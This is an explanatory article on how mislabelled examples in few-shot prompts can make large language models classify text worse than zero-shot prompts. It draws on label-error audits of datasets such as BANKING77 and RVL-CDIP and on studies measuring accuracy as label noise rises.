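# Why few-shot prompts with mislabelled examples can do worse than zero-shot prompts

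## What are zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and label noise?

Text classification means assigning each piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or lost card or late transfer for a message to a bank. A large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a passage continues, can do this without training on the task. Someone writes a prompt, which is the text the model receives, and the model continues it with a label.

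A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the text to classify, and usually lists the classes. A few-shot prompt also contains k labelled examples, called exemplars or demonstrations, before that text. Neither prompt changes the model's weights. Researchers call the model's use of the examples in-context learning.

Correct examples usually raise accuracy. Call the rise, few-shot accuracy with correct labels minus zero-shot accuracy, the clean gain. Wrong labels among the examples lower accuracy again, and the drop from correct to wrong labels is the noise loss. By simple arithmetic:

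few-shot accuracy with wrong labels = zero-shot accuracy + clean gain − noise loss

The few-shot prompt therefore scores below the zero-shot prompt exactly when the noise loss exceeds the clean gain. With the same few wrong labels, it can still score higher on a task where examples help a great deal, but lower on a task the model already does well from the instruction alone.

### One task written both ways

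BANKING77 is a set of 13,083 customer queries to a bank, each with one of 77 labels for what the customer wants (the "intent"). It comes from *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020). Four of its intents make a small task. The zero-shot prompt might read:

```
Classify the query as one of: card_delivery_estimate,
card_not_working, contactless_not_working, transfer_timing.

Query: How many days until my replacement card comes?
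Intent:
```

And a few-shot prompt with k = 4:

```
Classify the query as one of: card_delivery_estimate,
card_not_working, contactless_not_working, transfer_timing.

Query: Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?
Intent: card_delivery_estimate

Query: I cannot seem to use my card.
Intent: card_not_working

Query: how many days processing new card?
Intent: contactless_not_working          <-- WRONG

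Query: How long am I to wait before the transfer gets to my account?
Intent: transfer_timing

Query: How many days until my replacement card comes?
Intent:
```

The arrow is for the reader and would not appear in the prompt. The mistake is real. *Label Errors in BANKING77* (Ying and Thomas, 2022) lists that query with that label among the suspect items in the training data. The mistake is also unlucky for this prompt, because the mislabelled query is close in meaning to the query at the end.

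### How a label is scored

The prediction is the most probable label given the prompt. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, write it this way, with C for the set of classes, x for the text to classify and (x₁, y₁) … (xₖ, yₖ) for the examples:

zero-shot: the y in C with the highest P(y | x)

few-shot: the y in C with the highest P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

The simplest way to get these probabilities is to give every class a single letter. A model produces a raw score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot classification, keeps only the scores v of the option letters and turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

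P(class i) = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

Suppose the four intents above are A to D and their zero-shot scores are 5, 3, 4 and 1. The probabilities are 0.66, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.01, so the prediction is A, the delivery estimate. Suppose the mislabelled example raises the score of C, the contactless intent, and leaves the others unchanged. The prediction is still A if C's score rises to 4.9, but changes to C if it rises to 5.1. A wrong label can therefore shift the probabilities on every query but reduce accuracy only on those where the right class was slightly ahead.

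A label with several tokens can be scored by the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities or by their average. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) compares the two and points out that only the sum corresponds to the model's own distribution over the candidate labels; the average is a common heuristic. The two methods can rank labels differently. For example, a three-token label at −0.5 per token sums to −1.5, and a five-token label at −0.4 per token sums to −2.0, so the short label scores higher by sum and the long label scores higher by average. Min and colleagues also ran a "channel" version that scores the text given the label, rather than the label given the text.

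Models that reason before answering need different handling. *System1-Arena* (2026) reads the label probabilities of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, only after its reasoning message. A cruder method is to let the model write its answer and search the text for a class name. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes this as sufficient for classification, though it yields no probabilities. Any of these methods can be used to compare a zero-shot prompt with a few-shot one, provided both are scored the same way. Otherwise part of the difference comes from the scoring rule.

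### What the examples convey

Min and colleagues separated four things that a model could learn from examples: the label set, the format (an input followed by a label), the kind of text to expect, and the mapping from input to label. They then disrupted each one in turn, in models from GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Replacing the real label names with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 percentage points when the model predicted the label directly. Replacing the real inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When the examples didn't pair inputs with labels, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. The mapping mattered least, with random labels lowering performance by 0 to 5 points on average.

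Those models date from 2022 or earlier, and the prompts were minimal, which left a lot for the examples to supply. The zero-shot banking prompt above already names the four intents and asks for one of them, so examples would add only a sample of how customers write and the mapping from messages to intents.

The mislabelled example in that prompt still shows a genuine customer query followed by a valid label in the right format. Only the mapping from query to label is wrong. How much this matters depends on how much the model needs examples to work out the mapping. In BANKING77 it sometimes does need them, because the names alone don't show which queries belong under *card_arrival* and which under *card_delivery_estimate*.

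### Kinds of label noise, and where they come from

Label noise means wrong labels, either in the prompt or in the example pool, the labelled dataset from which the prompt's examples are drawn. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) sets out the usual notation, a table of probabilities in which Tᵢⱼ is the chance that an item of true class i has the label j.

Uniform random noise spreads errors evenly across the wrong labels. With m classes and a noise rate r (the share of labels that are wrong), an item keeps its true label with probability 1 − r and takes each other label with probability r/(m − 1). Researchers like this kind of noise because it is easy to generate. The closest thing in real data is probably the labels of inattentive crowd workers, who are paid per item on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum,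 Calderon and colleagues, 2024), three minimally screened crowd workers labelled each of 400 items for factual consistency. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two experts reached 0.49 on 222 contested items, and 0.85 after discussing them.

Permuted labels are swapped according to one consistent rule. For example, every positive review is labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". All the labels are wrong, but the inputs still predict them perfectly. Experimenters permute labels on purpose to test whether a model follows its examples or its prior knowledge. A script can also permute them by accident if it reads numbered classes in the wrong order.

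Confusion between similar classes is much more common in real data. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, and assigned new labels to 3,878 items filed as letters, 84% of which were memos. They trace the errors to unspecified boundaries between the categories, which had no written definitions in the original release. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, likewise concluded that the noise in common benchmarks is mainly systematic.

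Some items are ambiguous, meaning that more than one label is defensible. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave the same written rules to three doctoral students and 13 language models for 14 political-science tasks. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, the models matched a given student on about 89% of the texts where the other two students agreed, and on 66% where those two split. Rewriting the rules for one task removed some of the ambiguity, raising agreement among the students from 0.27 to 0.64 (Krippendorff's alpha). It is awkward to call a label on an ambiguous text "wrong", but a prompt's examples may follow one reading of such texts while the test labels follow another.

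Out-of-scope items fit none of the classes. RVL-CDIP contains 494 pages whose text includes the phrase "image not available", and 375 of them are labelled *advertisement*. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predict *advertisement* for every such page in the test set. An out-of-scope example in a prompt misrepresents both the kind of input the task involves and how inputs map to labels.

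Experts also mislabel examples, and Nahum and colleagues list fatigue, inattention, inadequate guidelines and the subjectivity of the task among the causes. A growing share of labels now comes from other language models. These labels are not necessarily worse. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, recent models agreed with the doctoral students more closely than 165 crowd workers did. But a model's errors can be systematic. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of a model that consistently misclassifies certain topics, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a measured case from hate-speech detection on TikTok. Classifiers trained on a GPT model's labels made about 2.1 false alarms per miss, the same as classifiers trained on human labels, while those trained on a Qwen model's labels made between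 2.8 and 3.4. In a few-shot prompt, systematic errors can produce several examples that fit the same wrong rule.

### Labels replaced and labels wrong

Experimenters often add noise by picking a share p of the examples and drawing a new label for each at random. Some of the new labels are correct by luck. With m classes and a uniform draw, the true label comes back with probability 1/m, so the noise rate is

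r = p × (1 − 1/m) = p(m − 1)/m

Replacing 60% of the labels in a two-class task makes 30% of them wrong.

| Share replaced | Wrong with 2 classes | Wrong with 5 classes | Wrong with 77 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 16% | 19.7% |
| 60% | 30% | 48% | 59.2% |
| 100% | 50% | 80% | 98.7% |

Studies define the noise percentage differently. Min and colleagues draw replacement labels from the whole label set, including the correct label. Kang, Son and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, flip each chosen label to a different class, so their percentage is the noise rate itself. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) gives the formulas for both conventions. On a two-class task, "60% noise" leaves 70% of the labels correct under random replacement but only 40% under flipping, so most of the flipped examples support the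 reversed mapping. Random replacement makes at most 50% of the labels wrong on average, even when every label is replaced.

The formula also assumes that every class is equally likely to be drawn. If the new labels follow the class frequencies of the dataset, the chance that a new label happens to be correct is the sum of the squared frequencies. For a 90/10 split that is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so replacing every label makes only 18% of them wrong on average.

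### How many labels are wrong in practice

Estimates of label noise depend heavily on who checked the labels and which ones they checked. Northcutt and colleagues made the best-known early estimate, an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten test sets of images, text and audio. Software flagged suspicious items, and five crowd workers then judged each flagged item (or a sample, in the two largest sets). Nobody checked the unflagged items, so the true rate could be higher. Ying and Thomas ran two automatic filters over the 10,003 training queries of BANKING77 and flagged 1,428 (14%), but nobody reviewed them, so some may be correctly labelled. Nahum and colleagues sent experts only the items on which language models disagreed with the original label, which misses any error the models shared.

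In more recent audits, people read every example. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) did this for a smaller document collection in *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset*, and seven student annotators then spent about two years reading all 400,000 RVL-CDIP pages. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) covers two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, where either the formula or the class label may be wrong. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) compares the name tags on each word of CoNLL-2003, a news dataset, with those in a corrected edition.

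| Dataset | Share wrong | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | at least 1.1% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CoNLL-2003 (name tags) | 1.2% of words | *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* |
| IMDB (film reviews) | at least 2.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| Amazon Reviews | about 3.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 6.2% | Nahum and colleagues |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 8.1% | Nahum and colleagues |
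| RVL-CDIP (documents) | 10.5% | Larson and Leach |
| Tobacco3482 (documents) | 11.7%, and 16.7% with several valid labels | Lim and colleagues |
| BANKING77 (bank queries) | 14% suspect | Ying and Thomas |
| MNBM (summaries) | 16.9% | Nahum and colleagues |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 21.2% | Nahum and colleagues |
| FOLIO (logic) | 42.5% | *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* |

The RVL-CDIP total is the sum of 5.2% out-of-scope pages, 3.8% in the wrong class and 1.5% that fit several classes. Larson and Leach warn that automatic detection misses the most systematic errors, because a model trained on labels with frequent errors in the same direction learns the mistaken convention and predicts it with high confidence. An average can also hide large differences between classes, as in RVL-CDIP, where 1.5% of résumés have a bad label, compared with 31.3% of letters.

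Even a modest rate of wrong labels can put a mislabelled example in the prompt. If someone draws 16 examples at random from a pool with 2.9% wrong labels, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.971¹⁶, or 38%. At RVL-CDIP's label error rate, the chance is 83%. For four examples drawn only from that dataset's letter category, it is 78%.

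## Have wrong labels made few-shot worse than zero-shot?

Wrong labels have made few-shot prompts do worse than zero-shot prompts in at least one experiment with real annotation errors. The experiment used BANKING77 queries and a model that is now obsolete, but unlike most comparisons, it includes few-shot accuracy with corrected labels.

### The banking experiment

In *Ensuring Reliable Few-Shot Prompt Selection for LLMs* (July 2023), Mauck and Mueller had OpenAI's Davinci, a GPT-3 model, sort queries into 50 intents from a reduced version of BANKING77. They had a pool of about 1,000 labelled queries to use as examples and about 500 queries for testing. Their few-shot prompt listed the intents, then gave one randomly chosen example of each, according to the pool's labels. They used the same 50 examples for every test query.

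This prompt got 59.6% of the test queries right. When Mauck and Mueller then read through the pool, they found queries with plainly wrong labels, and a few that had nothing to do with banking. They first tried a warning in the prompt that some of the labels might be wrong, and accuracy came out at 62.0%. They then removed the examples, which made it a zero-shot prompt, and got 67.4%. (That prompt must still have listed the intents, since the model could hardly have guessed their exact names.)

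Finally, they ran the pool through Cleanlab Studio, a commercial program that looks for suspicious labels and replaces them with more plausible ones. For instance, it suggested *change_pin* for a query about changing a PIN that had been labelled *getting_spare_card*. With examples from the corrected pool, accuracy reached 72.0%.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Right answers, if the test set had 500 queries |
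|---|---|---|
| 50 examples, original labels | 59.6% | 298 |
| 50 examples, original labels, with a warning | 62.0% | 310 |
| No examples | 67.4% | 337 |
| 50 examples, corrected labels | 72.0% | 360 |

These scores give both quantities defined earlier:

clean gain = 72.0 − 67.4 = 4.6 points

noise loss = 72.0 − 59.6 = 12.4 points

Correctly labelled examples raised the score a little, but the label errors lowered it by nearly three times as much, so the few-shot prompt scored 7.8 points below the zero-shot one. Without the score for corrected labels, it would have been easy to conclude that examples don't help on this task.

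The prompt was fragile because it had only one example per intent. If a PIN query is labelled *getting_spare_card*, the prompt contains no real request for a spare card, and the PIN query competes with the example for *change_pin*. Suppose 14% of the pool's labels are wrong, the share that Ying and Thomas flagged as suspect in the full training data. With one example per intent, about 14% of intents would have a wrong example. With three, only about 5% would have a wrong majority.

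### How far to trust the numbers

With 500 test queries, an accuracy p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/500). That is 2.0 to 2.2 points for each of the four scores, and about 3 points for the difference between two of them.

| Comparison | Difference | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Warning against no warning | 2.4 points | 0.8 |
| Clean gain | 4.6 points | 1.6 |
| Zero-shot against original labels | 7.8 points | 2.6 |
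| Noise loss | 12.4 points | 4.2 |

The gain from the warning is well within chance, and even at face value it recovers only a fifth of the loss from label noise. The gain from clean labels is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 10 points. Zero-shot's lead over the original labels is harder to attribute to chance. All four prompts were tested on the same queries, so a paired test, which uses only the queries where two prompts' results differ, could be more precise, but it would require each prompt's answer to each query.

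Those standard errors account for chance variation from the test queries but not from the choice of examples, which Mauck and Mueller did not measure with repeated draws. Kang and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the variation from examples can be. They corrupted example labels at random with ten seeds, and the accuracy of Llama2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.35 points, depending on the dataset. But they picked new examples for each test item, so good and bad draws partly cancelled out. With a single set of 50 examples, a bad draw affects every test query.

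The published code also redraws the examples from the corrected pool, so some of the texts may have changed along with the labels. If an ordinary banking query replaced an out-of-scope message, any resulting improvement would count as noise loss.

Mauck and Mueller give no noise rate for the pool or for the prompt. The best substitute comes from Ying and Thomas, who flagged 965 queries using confident learning, the statistical technique behind Cleanlab Studio, and others by searching for near-identical queries with different labels. By this estimate, five to seven of the 50 examples would be suspect, whether we count only the queries flagged by confident learning or those flagged by both methods.

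Seven wrong examples directly affect at most 14 intents, the seven they are labelled as and the seven they belong to. If all intents are equally common, that is 28% of the test queries. Accuracy on those queries would have to fall by 44 points to produce an overall loss of 12.4 points, which is possible but a large drop. Perhaps the pool was noisier than the full dataset, the errors also affected predictions for unrelated intents, or the draw was unlucky.

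The "corrected" labels were not necessarily correct either. The two filters Ying and Thomas used flagged only 127 queries in common, and proposed the same new label for just 80 of them. Automatic correction can also add errors. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), one method raised the share of wrong labels in a set of news articles from 19% to 29.9%. If fully correct labels would have given a score above 72.0%, the clean gain and the noise loss are both too low by the same amount. The 7.8-point gap between them would not change, because it depends only on the zero-shot score and the score with the original labels.

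Wrong labels in the test set could affect that gap. *Beware of Unreliable Data in Model Evaluation* (Mauck and Mueller, 2023) describes a case where errors in the test labels made the wrong prompt look best for classifying text as polite or impolite.

The banking article also has a conflict of interest. When Mauck and Mueller published it, Mauck was a data scientist at Cleanlab, which sold the correction program the article recommends. A low score before correction and a high score after it both help to sell such a program. Mauck and Mueller released the pool, the test set and a notebook with the code, though a rerun today would need a different model.

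Newer models do far better on these queries. *RuleChef* (2026) reports over 98% accuracy for the open-weight model Kimi-K2 when prompted directly on 200 test queries from 25 of the BANKING77 intents, though this is easier than choosing among 50. If zero-shot accuracy is 98%, correctly labelled examples can add at most 2 points, so the few-shot prompt does worse than zero-shot whenever wrong labels lower accuracy by more than that. Few-shot prompts can therefore tolerate fewer wrong labels with a stronger model, unless each wrong label also lowers its accuracy less.

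### The opposite result on the same dataset

*Few-shot Prompting*, part of the documentation for Refuel's labelling software, reports that few-shot prompts were more accurate than zero-shot prompts on the full set of 77 intents. The test used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and 1,998 queries, with uncorrected labels. Zero-shot accuracy was 70.2%. Using the same ten random examples for every query raised it to 73.2%, and choosing the ten most similar examples for each query raised it to 79.0%.

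Here the gain from clean examples must have exceeded the loss from wrong labels, though neither is known without a corrected score. The ten fixed examples lead by about two standard errors, so their advantage is less certain than it looks. Much of the contrast with the Davinci result could come from different exposure to errors. At 14% noise, ten examples contain one or two wrong labels, which affect at most four of the 77 intents. For most intents, the model has no example and must rely on the intent's name. Refuel also has a product to promote, and its advice that choosing examples is "almost always advisable" over zero-shot goes further than these figures support.

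In a 2023 study, a domain expert picked three representative queries for each of the 77 intents to use as examples. These worked better than randomly selected queries, according to the dataset card that eloukas posted on Hugging Face. The expert presumably avoided both mislabelled queries and correctly labelled ones that were odd or vague, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels.

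### Other comparisons with real errors

Few experiments include scores for zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts with the annotators' own errors, and few-shot prompts with those errors corrected. None from 2025 or 2026 appears to include all three for the same model and task.

Some papers compare zero-shot and few-shot prompts without also testing corrected labels. In *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025), few-shot prompts sometimes did worse than zero-shot ones on standard datasets such as film reviews and news. The paper suggests that examples drawn at random from the training set introduced noise or bias, but it has no run with corrected labels to check this. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 4 Scout also did best with no examples.

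Examples can do harm even when their labels are correct, so a drop like this doesn't prove that labels were wrong. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reworded examples while keeping their labels correct, and accuracy still fell substantially, especially in smaller models.

*The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on classifying software requirements, with between 0 and 160 examples in the prompt. GPT-4o's F1 score, which balances missed items against false alarms, was 76% on the original dataset and 90.5% after the researchers relabelled it. They suspected that the original labels followed an outdated version of an industry standard, while GPT-4o had learned the newer one. But the relabelling also cut the classes from 12 to 9 and applied to the test items as well as the examples, so part of the rise may come from an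 easier task and fairer marking.

The same problem affects the classifier that Ying and Thomas trained. Its accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4% when they dropped the suspect queries, but they also removed those queries, which were probably among the hardest, from the evaluation.

A third group of studies corrected real labels and then trained classifiers on them instead of putting them in a prompt. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied emotions and moral judgements, where annotators often disagree for good reasons. It placed a text and its label among the examples in a prompt, then asked a language model to label the same text. If the model gave a different label instead of copying the one it was shown, the study used the model's label as the correction. Small classifiers trained on the corrected labels did better. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) had a newer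 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review emotion labels, and retrained three classifiers on its revisions. Correct labels may matter more in training than in a prompt, because a classifier has to learn the whole mapping from text to label in training, while a language model has already learned part of it.

Many experimenters create the label errors themselves. *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (2025) is motivated by the noise likely to exist in real example pools, but its experiments flip labels at random. Kang and colleagues also cite real errors in hate-speech data, but they test only artificial ones and report no zero-shot score.

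Random flips are a convenient substitute for real labelling mistakes, and sometimes they do little harm. In *PICLe* (2024), the task was to find the names of entities in a text, and prompts with heavily altered labels still beat zero-shot as long as some of the correct entities remained. Real mistakes may behave differently because they can look reasonable, as when an annotator confuses two similar intents. *Detecting Label Errors by Using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong et al., 2022) found human-made errors harder to detect than synthetic ones, and argues that they make a better standard for evaluation.

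Mislabelled data is available for such experiments. The re-annotation in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) put the share of wrong labels at 23.3% in a published sentiment dataset and 48.7% in a hate-speech one. The convention of keeping published labels is probably part of what holds these experiments back. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) acknowledges the criticism of BANKING77's labels but keeps the originals for consistency with earlier work.

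### How much clean gain there is to lose

Without more three-way comparisons, the gain from correctly labelled examples on other tasks at least indicates how large the loss from wrong labels would have to be to make few-shot worse than zero-shot. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), eight examples with their normal labels raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight tasks from 69.5% to 79.3%. A loss as large as the one in the banking experiment would more than cancel that 9.8-point gain. But on one of the tasks, spotting duplicate questions, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 78.4%, so the same loss would still leave the few-shot prompt 25 points ahead.

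Gains were smaller in *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), where OpenAI models judged other text. Twenty examples added about 3 points for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano and 4 for GPT-4o. A third of the loss that noise caused in the banking experiment would be enough to cancel these gains.

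## How fast does accuracy fall as labels go wrong?

In the banking experiment, perhaps 10 to 14% of the examples had wrong labels and accuracy fell by 12.4 points, or about one point for each percentage point of noise. To measure this relationship properly, researchers take clean examples, corrupt a known share of the labels and plot accuracy against that share. Most of these curves date from 2022 and 2023 and come from models that are now obsolete. They started a dispute over how much models use the labels in their examples at all, and *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) still lists evidence on both sides.

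### The case that labels barely matter

Min and colleagues tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. They scored each model both directly and with the channel method, which uses the probability of the text given the label, and counted the two versions separately, for a total of 12 models. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 with multiple-choice questions, but ran the two largest models on only six of them. Each prompt had 16 randomly chosen examples, and each experiment used three to five different draws.

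Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still beat zero-shot prompts, so this loss was smaller than the gain from correctly labelled examples.

On nine of the datasets, Min and colleagues also made a fixed share of the labels wrong, up to all 16. One model they tested was MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on many tasks in the few-shot format. With every label wrong, it kept 92% of the gain over zero-shot that correct labels gave it on classification, and all of that gain on multiple choice. Min and colleagues suspect that the extra training encouraged it to use the format of the examples and ignore which label goes with which text. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain on multiple choice. On classification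 it lost nearly 10 points but still beat zero-shot.

One exception was the 13-billion-parameter fairseq model. When scored with the channel method, it did significantly better on classification with no examples than with correctly labelled ones, so its clean gain was negative. Three other models, including GPT-J, were no better than guessing on many classification datasets when scored directly. Wrong labels look harmless in those cases because the models had no accuracy above chance to lose. The loss also varied by dataset. The largest gap between correct and random labels was nearly 14 points, for GPT-J on sentences from financial news.

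### The case that they matter a great deal

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, ran similar experiments with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. They used 17 classification datasets, 16 examples per prompt and five draws, and reported accuracy for each dataset. In their introduction, they report a gap of up to 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels, for GPT-J on a hate-speech dataset. But in their full results, the gap is 67 points for GPT-J (80.5% against 14.0%) and 72 for GPT-NeoX.

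They proposed two measures. Label-correctness sensitivity is the slope β₁ of a straight line fitted to accuracy y against the share s of correct labels:

y = β₀ + β₁s

The ground-truth label effect ratio, or GLER, compares the loss from random labels with the gain from correct ones:

GLER = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − zero-shot accuracy)

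This is the noise loss for random labels divided by the clean gain. Yoo and colleagues clip the result to between 0 and 1.

GPT-J's results on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, show how the measures work.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Noise loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 examples, all labels correct | 90.3% | 0 |
| 25% of labels wrong | 75.8% | 14.4 points |
| 50% wrong | 59.4% | 30.8 points |
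| 75% wrong | 61.7% | 28.6 points |
| All wrong | 49.4% | 40.9 points |
| Random labels | 53.6% | 36.7 points |
| Zero-shot | 75.5% | |

A line through the first five scores shows accuracy falling by 0.38 points for each percentage point of wrong labels, or about 2.4 points for each wrong label out of 16. The line reaches the zero-shot score when 29% of labels are wrong, while interpolating between the measured scores gives 26%. Four or five wrong labels out of 16 are therefore enough to cancel the 14.8-point gain from correctly labelled examples.

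That break-even point is uncertain. With 25% of the labels wrong, the score varied by about 16 points across the five draws. Moving that score alone up or down by two standard errors would put the break-even point anywhere from about 13% to 37%.

The GLER for the same task is 36.7 / 14.8, or 2.5, which becomes 1 after the cut-off. A value above 1 means that random labels pushed the few-shot prompt below zero-shot, and the cut-off hides this. It also hides the effect of labels on the hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J scored 80.5% with correct labels, 64.0% with random labels and 89.5% with no examples. The gain from correctly labelled examples is −9.0 points, so the ratio is −1.8 and becomes 0. That is the value for labels that have no effect, although replacing correct labels with random ones lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

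Across all 17 datasets, the average sensitivity was 0.31 for GPT-J and 0.30 for GPT-NeoX. On individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

Yoo and colleagues published scores for every dataset at five noise rates, so we can count how often GPT-J did worse with examples than without. The table below covers 16 datasets, because the seventeenth row in the published results exactly repeats another dataset's numbers, presumably by mistake. GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy on the 16 was 41.6%.

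| Share of labels wrong | Average few-shot accuracy | Datasets where few-shot was below zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.2% | 3 of 16 |
| 25% | 54.7% | 3 of 16 |
| 50% | 43.4% | 7 of 16 |
| 75% | 37.3% | 9 of 16 |
| 100% | 30.6% | 12 of 16 |

On average, the few-shot prompts are as accurate as zero-shot prompts when about 57% of the labels are wrong, but few of the individual datasets are near that average. On three of them, the examples lowered accuracy even with correct labels. On SST-2, few-shot and zero-shot accuracy were equal when 26% of the labels were wrong. On four datasets, the few-shot prompt beat zero-shot even with every label wrong.

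### What accuracy hides

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, randomised increasing shares of the labels for LLaMA-2-70B, a much larger model from Meta, again on SST-2. Their prompts held as many examples as would fit, up to 140. Accuracy stayed fairly level until they had randomised 60% of the labels, which makes about 30% wrong when there are two classes. Log likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right label, was already worse at 20%, the smallest share they tried, which makes about 10% wrong.

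Wrong labels can shift the probabilities without changing the prediction, as in the earlier example with four bank intents. This lowers the log likelihood but leaves accuracy the same. Suppose that on three reviews the right label's raw score exceeds the wrong label's by 4, 2 and 0.5. The right label's probabilities are then 0.98, 0.88 and 0.62. If mislabelled examples shrink each gap by 0.4, the probabilities fall to 0.97, 0.83 and 0.52. The model still gets all three right, but the average log likelihood drops from −0.21 to −0.29. If each gap shrinks by 1 instead, the third prediction becomes wrong, accuracy falls to two out of three, and the average log likelihood drops to −0.45.

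The same reasoning explains why accuracy can hold steady and then fall quickly. Suppose that the leads across queries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. An average lead of 4 gives an accuracy of 97.7%. Accuracy falls by about 4 points if the average lead drops to 3, by another 9 if it drops to 2, and by another 15 if it drops to 1. A model with a large average lead can therefore tolerate many wrong labels before its accuracy falls much. This probably helps explain why LLaMA-2-70B held steady with 30% of the labels wrong while GPT-J had lost 14 points at 25%, although the prompts also differed greatly in length.

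Accuracy is enough for deciding which prompt gives more right answers. Someone who uses the model's probabilities, for example to send uncertain cases to a person, will notice the damage with fewer wrong labels.

When every label was randomised and the prompt was filled with examples, LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy fell by 34.8 points on SST-2 and 24.4 on a set of news articles. It fell by only 3.6 points on MRPC, a paraphrase detection task.

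The loss of accuracy can depend on the order of the examples as well as the noise rate. In another experiment, Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of correct and flipped labels in different orders. On most tasks, the predictions leaned towards whichever labelling came later in the prompt. Four wrong labels just before the query may therefore reduce accuracy more than four at the start.

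### Why the studies disagree

Min and colleagues and Yoo and colleagues both mainly used minimal prompts, with the text followed by a label and no instruction or list of classes. Zero-shot scores with these prompts were often very low. In the results from Yoo and colleagues, GPT-J scored between 25% and 32% on three two-class hate-speech datasets, where random guessing would score 50%. Even randomly labelled examples show such a model which words to answer with, so they can work better than no examples. On the 16 datasets above, GPT-J averaged 43.5% with random labels and 41.6% with no examples, so the results from Yoo and colleagues agree with Min and colleagues on this point. The two groups disagree about the noise loss, which averaged 18.7 points for random labels on those datasets.

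Listing the classes in the zero-shot prompt would raise the score that a few-shot prompt with random labels has to beat. Better instructions may also reduce the accuracy lost to wrong labels. When Yoo and colleagues described the task in more detail, sensitivity to wrong labels fell without lowering accuracy. Min and colleagues also tried hand-written templates, and random labels still lowered performance only slightly.

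With two classes, random replacement leaves about half of the labels correct, so it tests the middle of the curve rather than the end, where every label is wrong. When Min and colleagues drew random labels in proportion to class frequency, which leaves even more of them correct, GPT-J's performance loss under the channel method shrank from 5.0 to 3.5 points.

Yoo and colleagues found that the model struggled even with correct labels on the datasets with sensitivity below 0.1. For example, on pairs of medical questions, where guessing gets about 50%, GPT-J scored 50.9% with correct labels and 44.9% with entirely wrong ones. Averaging results like this with those for SST-2 makes the typical loss in accuracy look small.

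Much of the 67-point drop on hate speech could come from the changed mix of labels in the prompt rather than from confusion about what hate speech is. GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy was 89.5% and its macro-F1 (the average of the classes' F1 scores) was 47.2%, exactly the scores of a model that always gives the most common label. When every example has a wrong label, that label becomes rare in the prompt, and the model seems to stop predicting it.

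On macro-F1, which Min and colleagues used for classification, the same gap is 35 points. To check the effect of class balance, Yoo and colleagues used balanced examples for the imbalanced datasets. Sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.31 for GPT-J, so class balance is only part of the explanation.

Yoo and colleagues found that performance barely fell as labels went wrong when they copied the earlier set-up, which used the channel method, macro-F1 and five datasets. It fell steeply when they used direct scoring, accuracy and all 17 datasets. On average, the channel method made performance less sensitive to wrong labels. They suggest this is because it scores the whole text, which is much longer than a label, so the prediction depends more on what the model learned in training and less on the examples.

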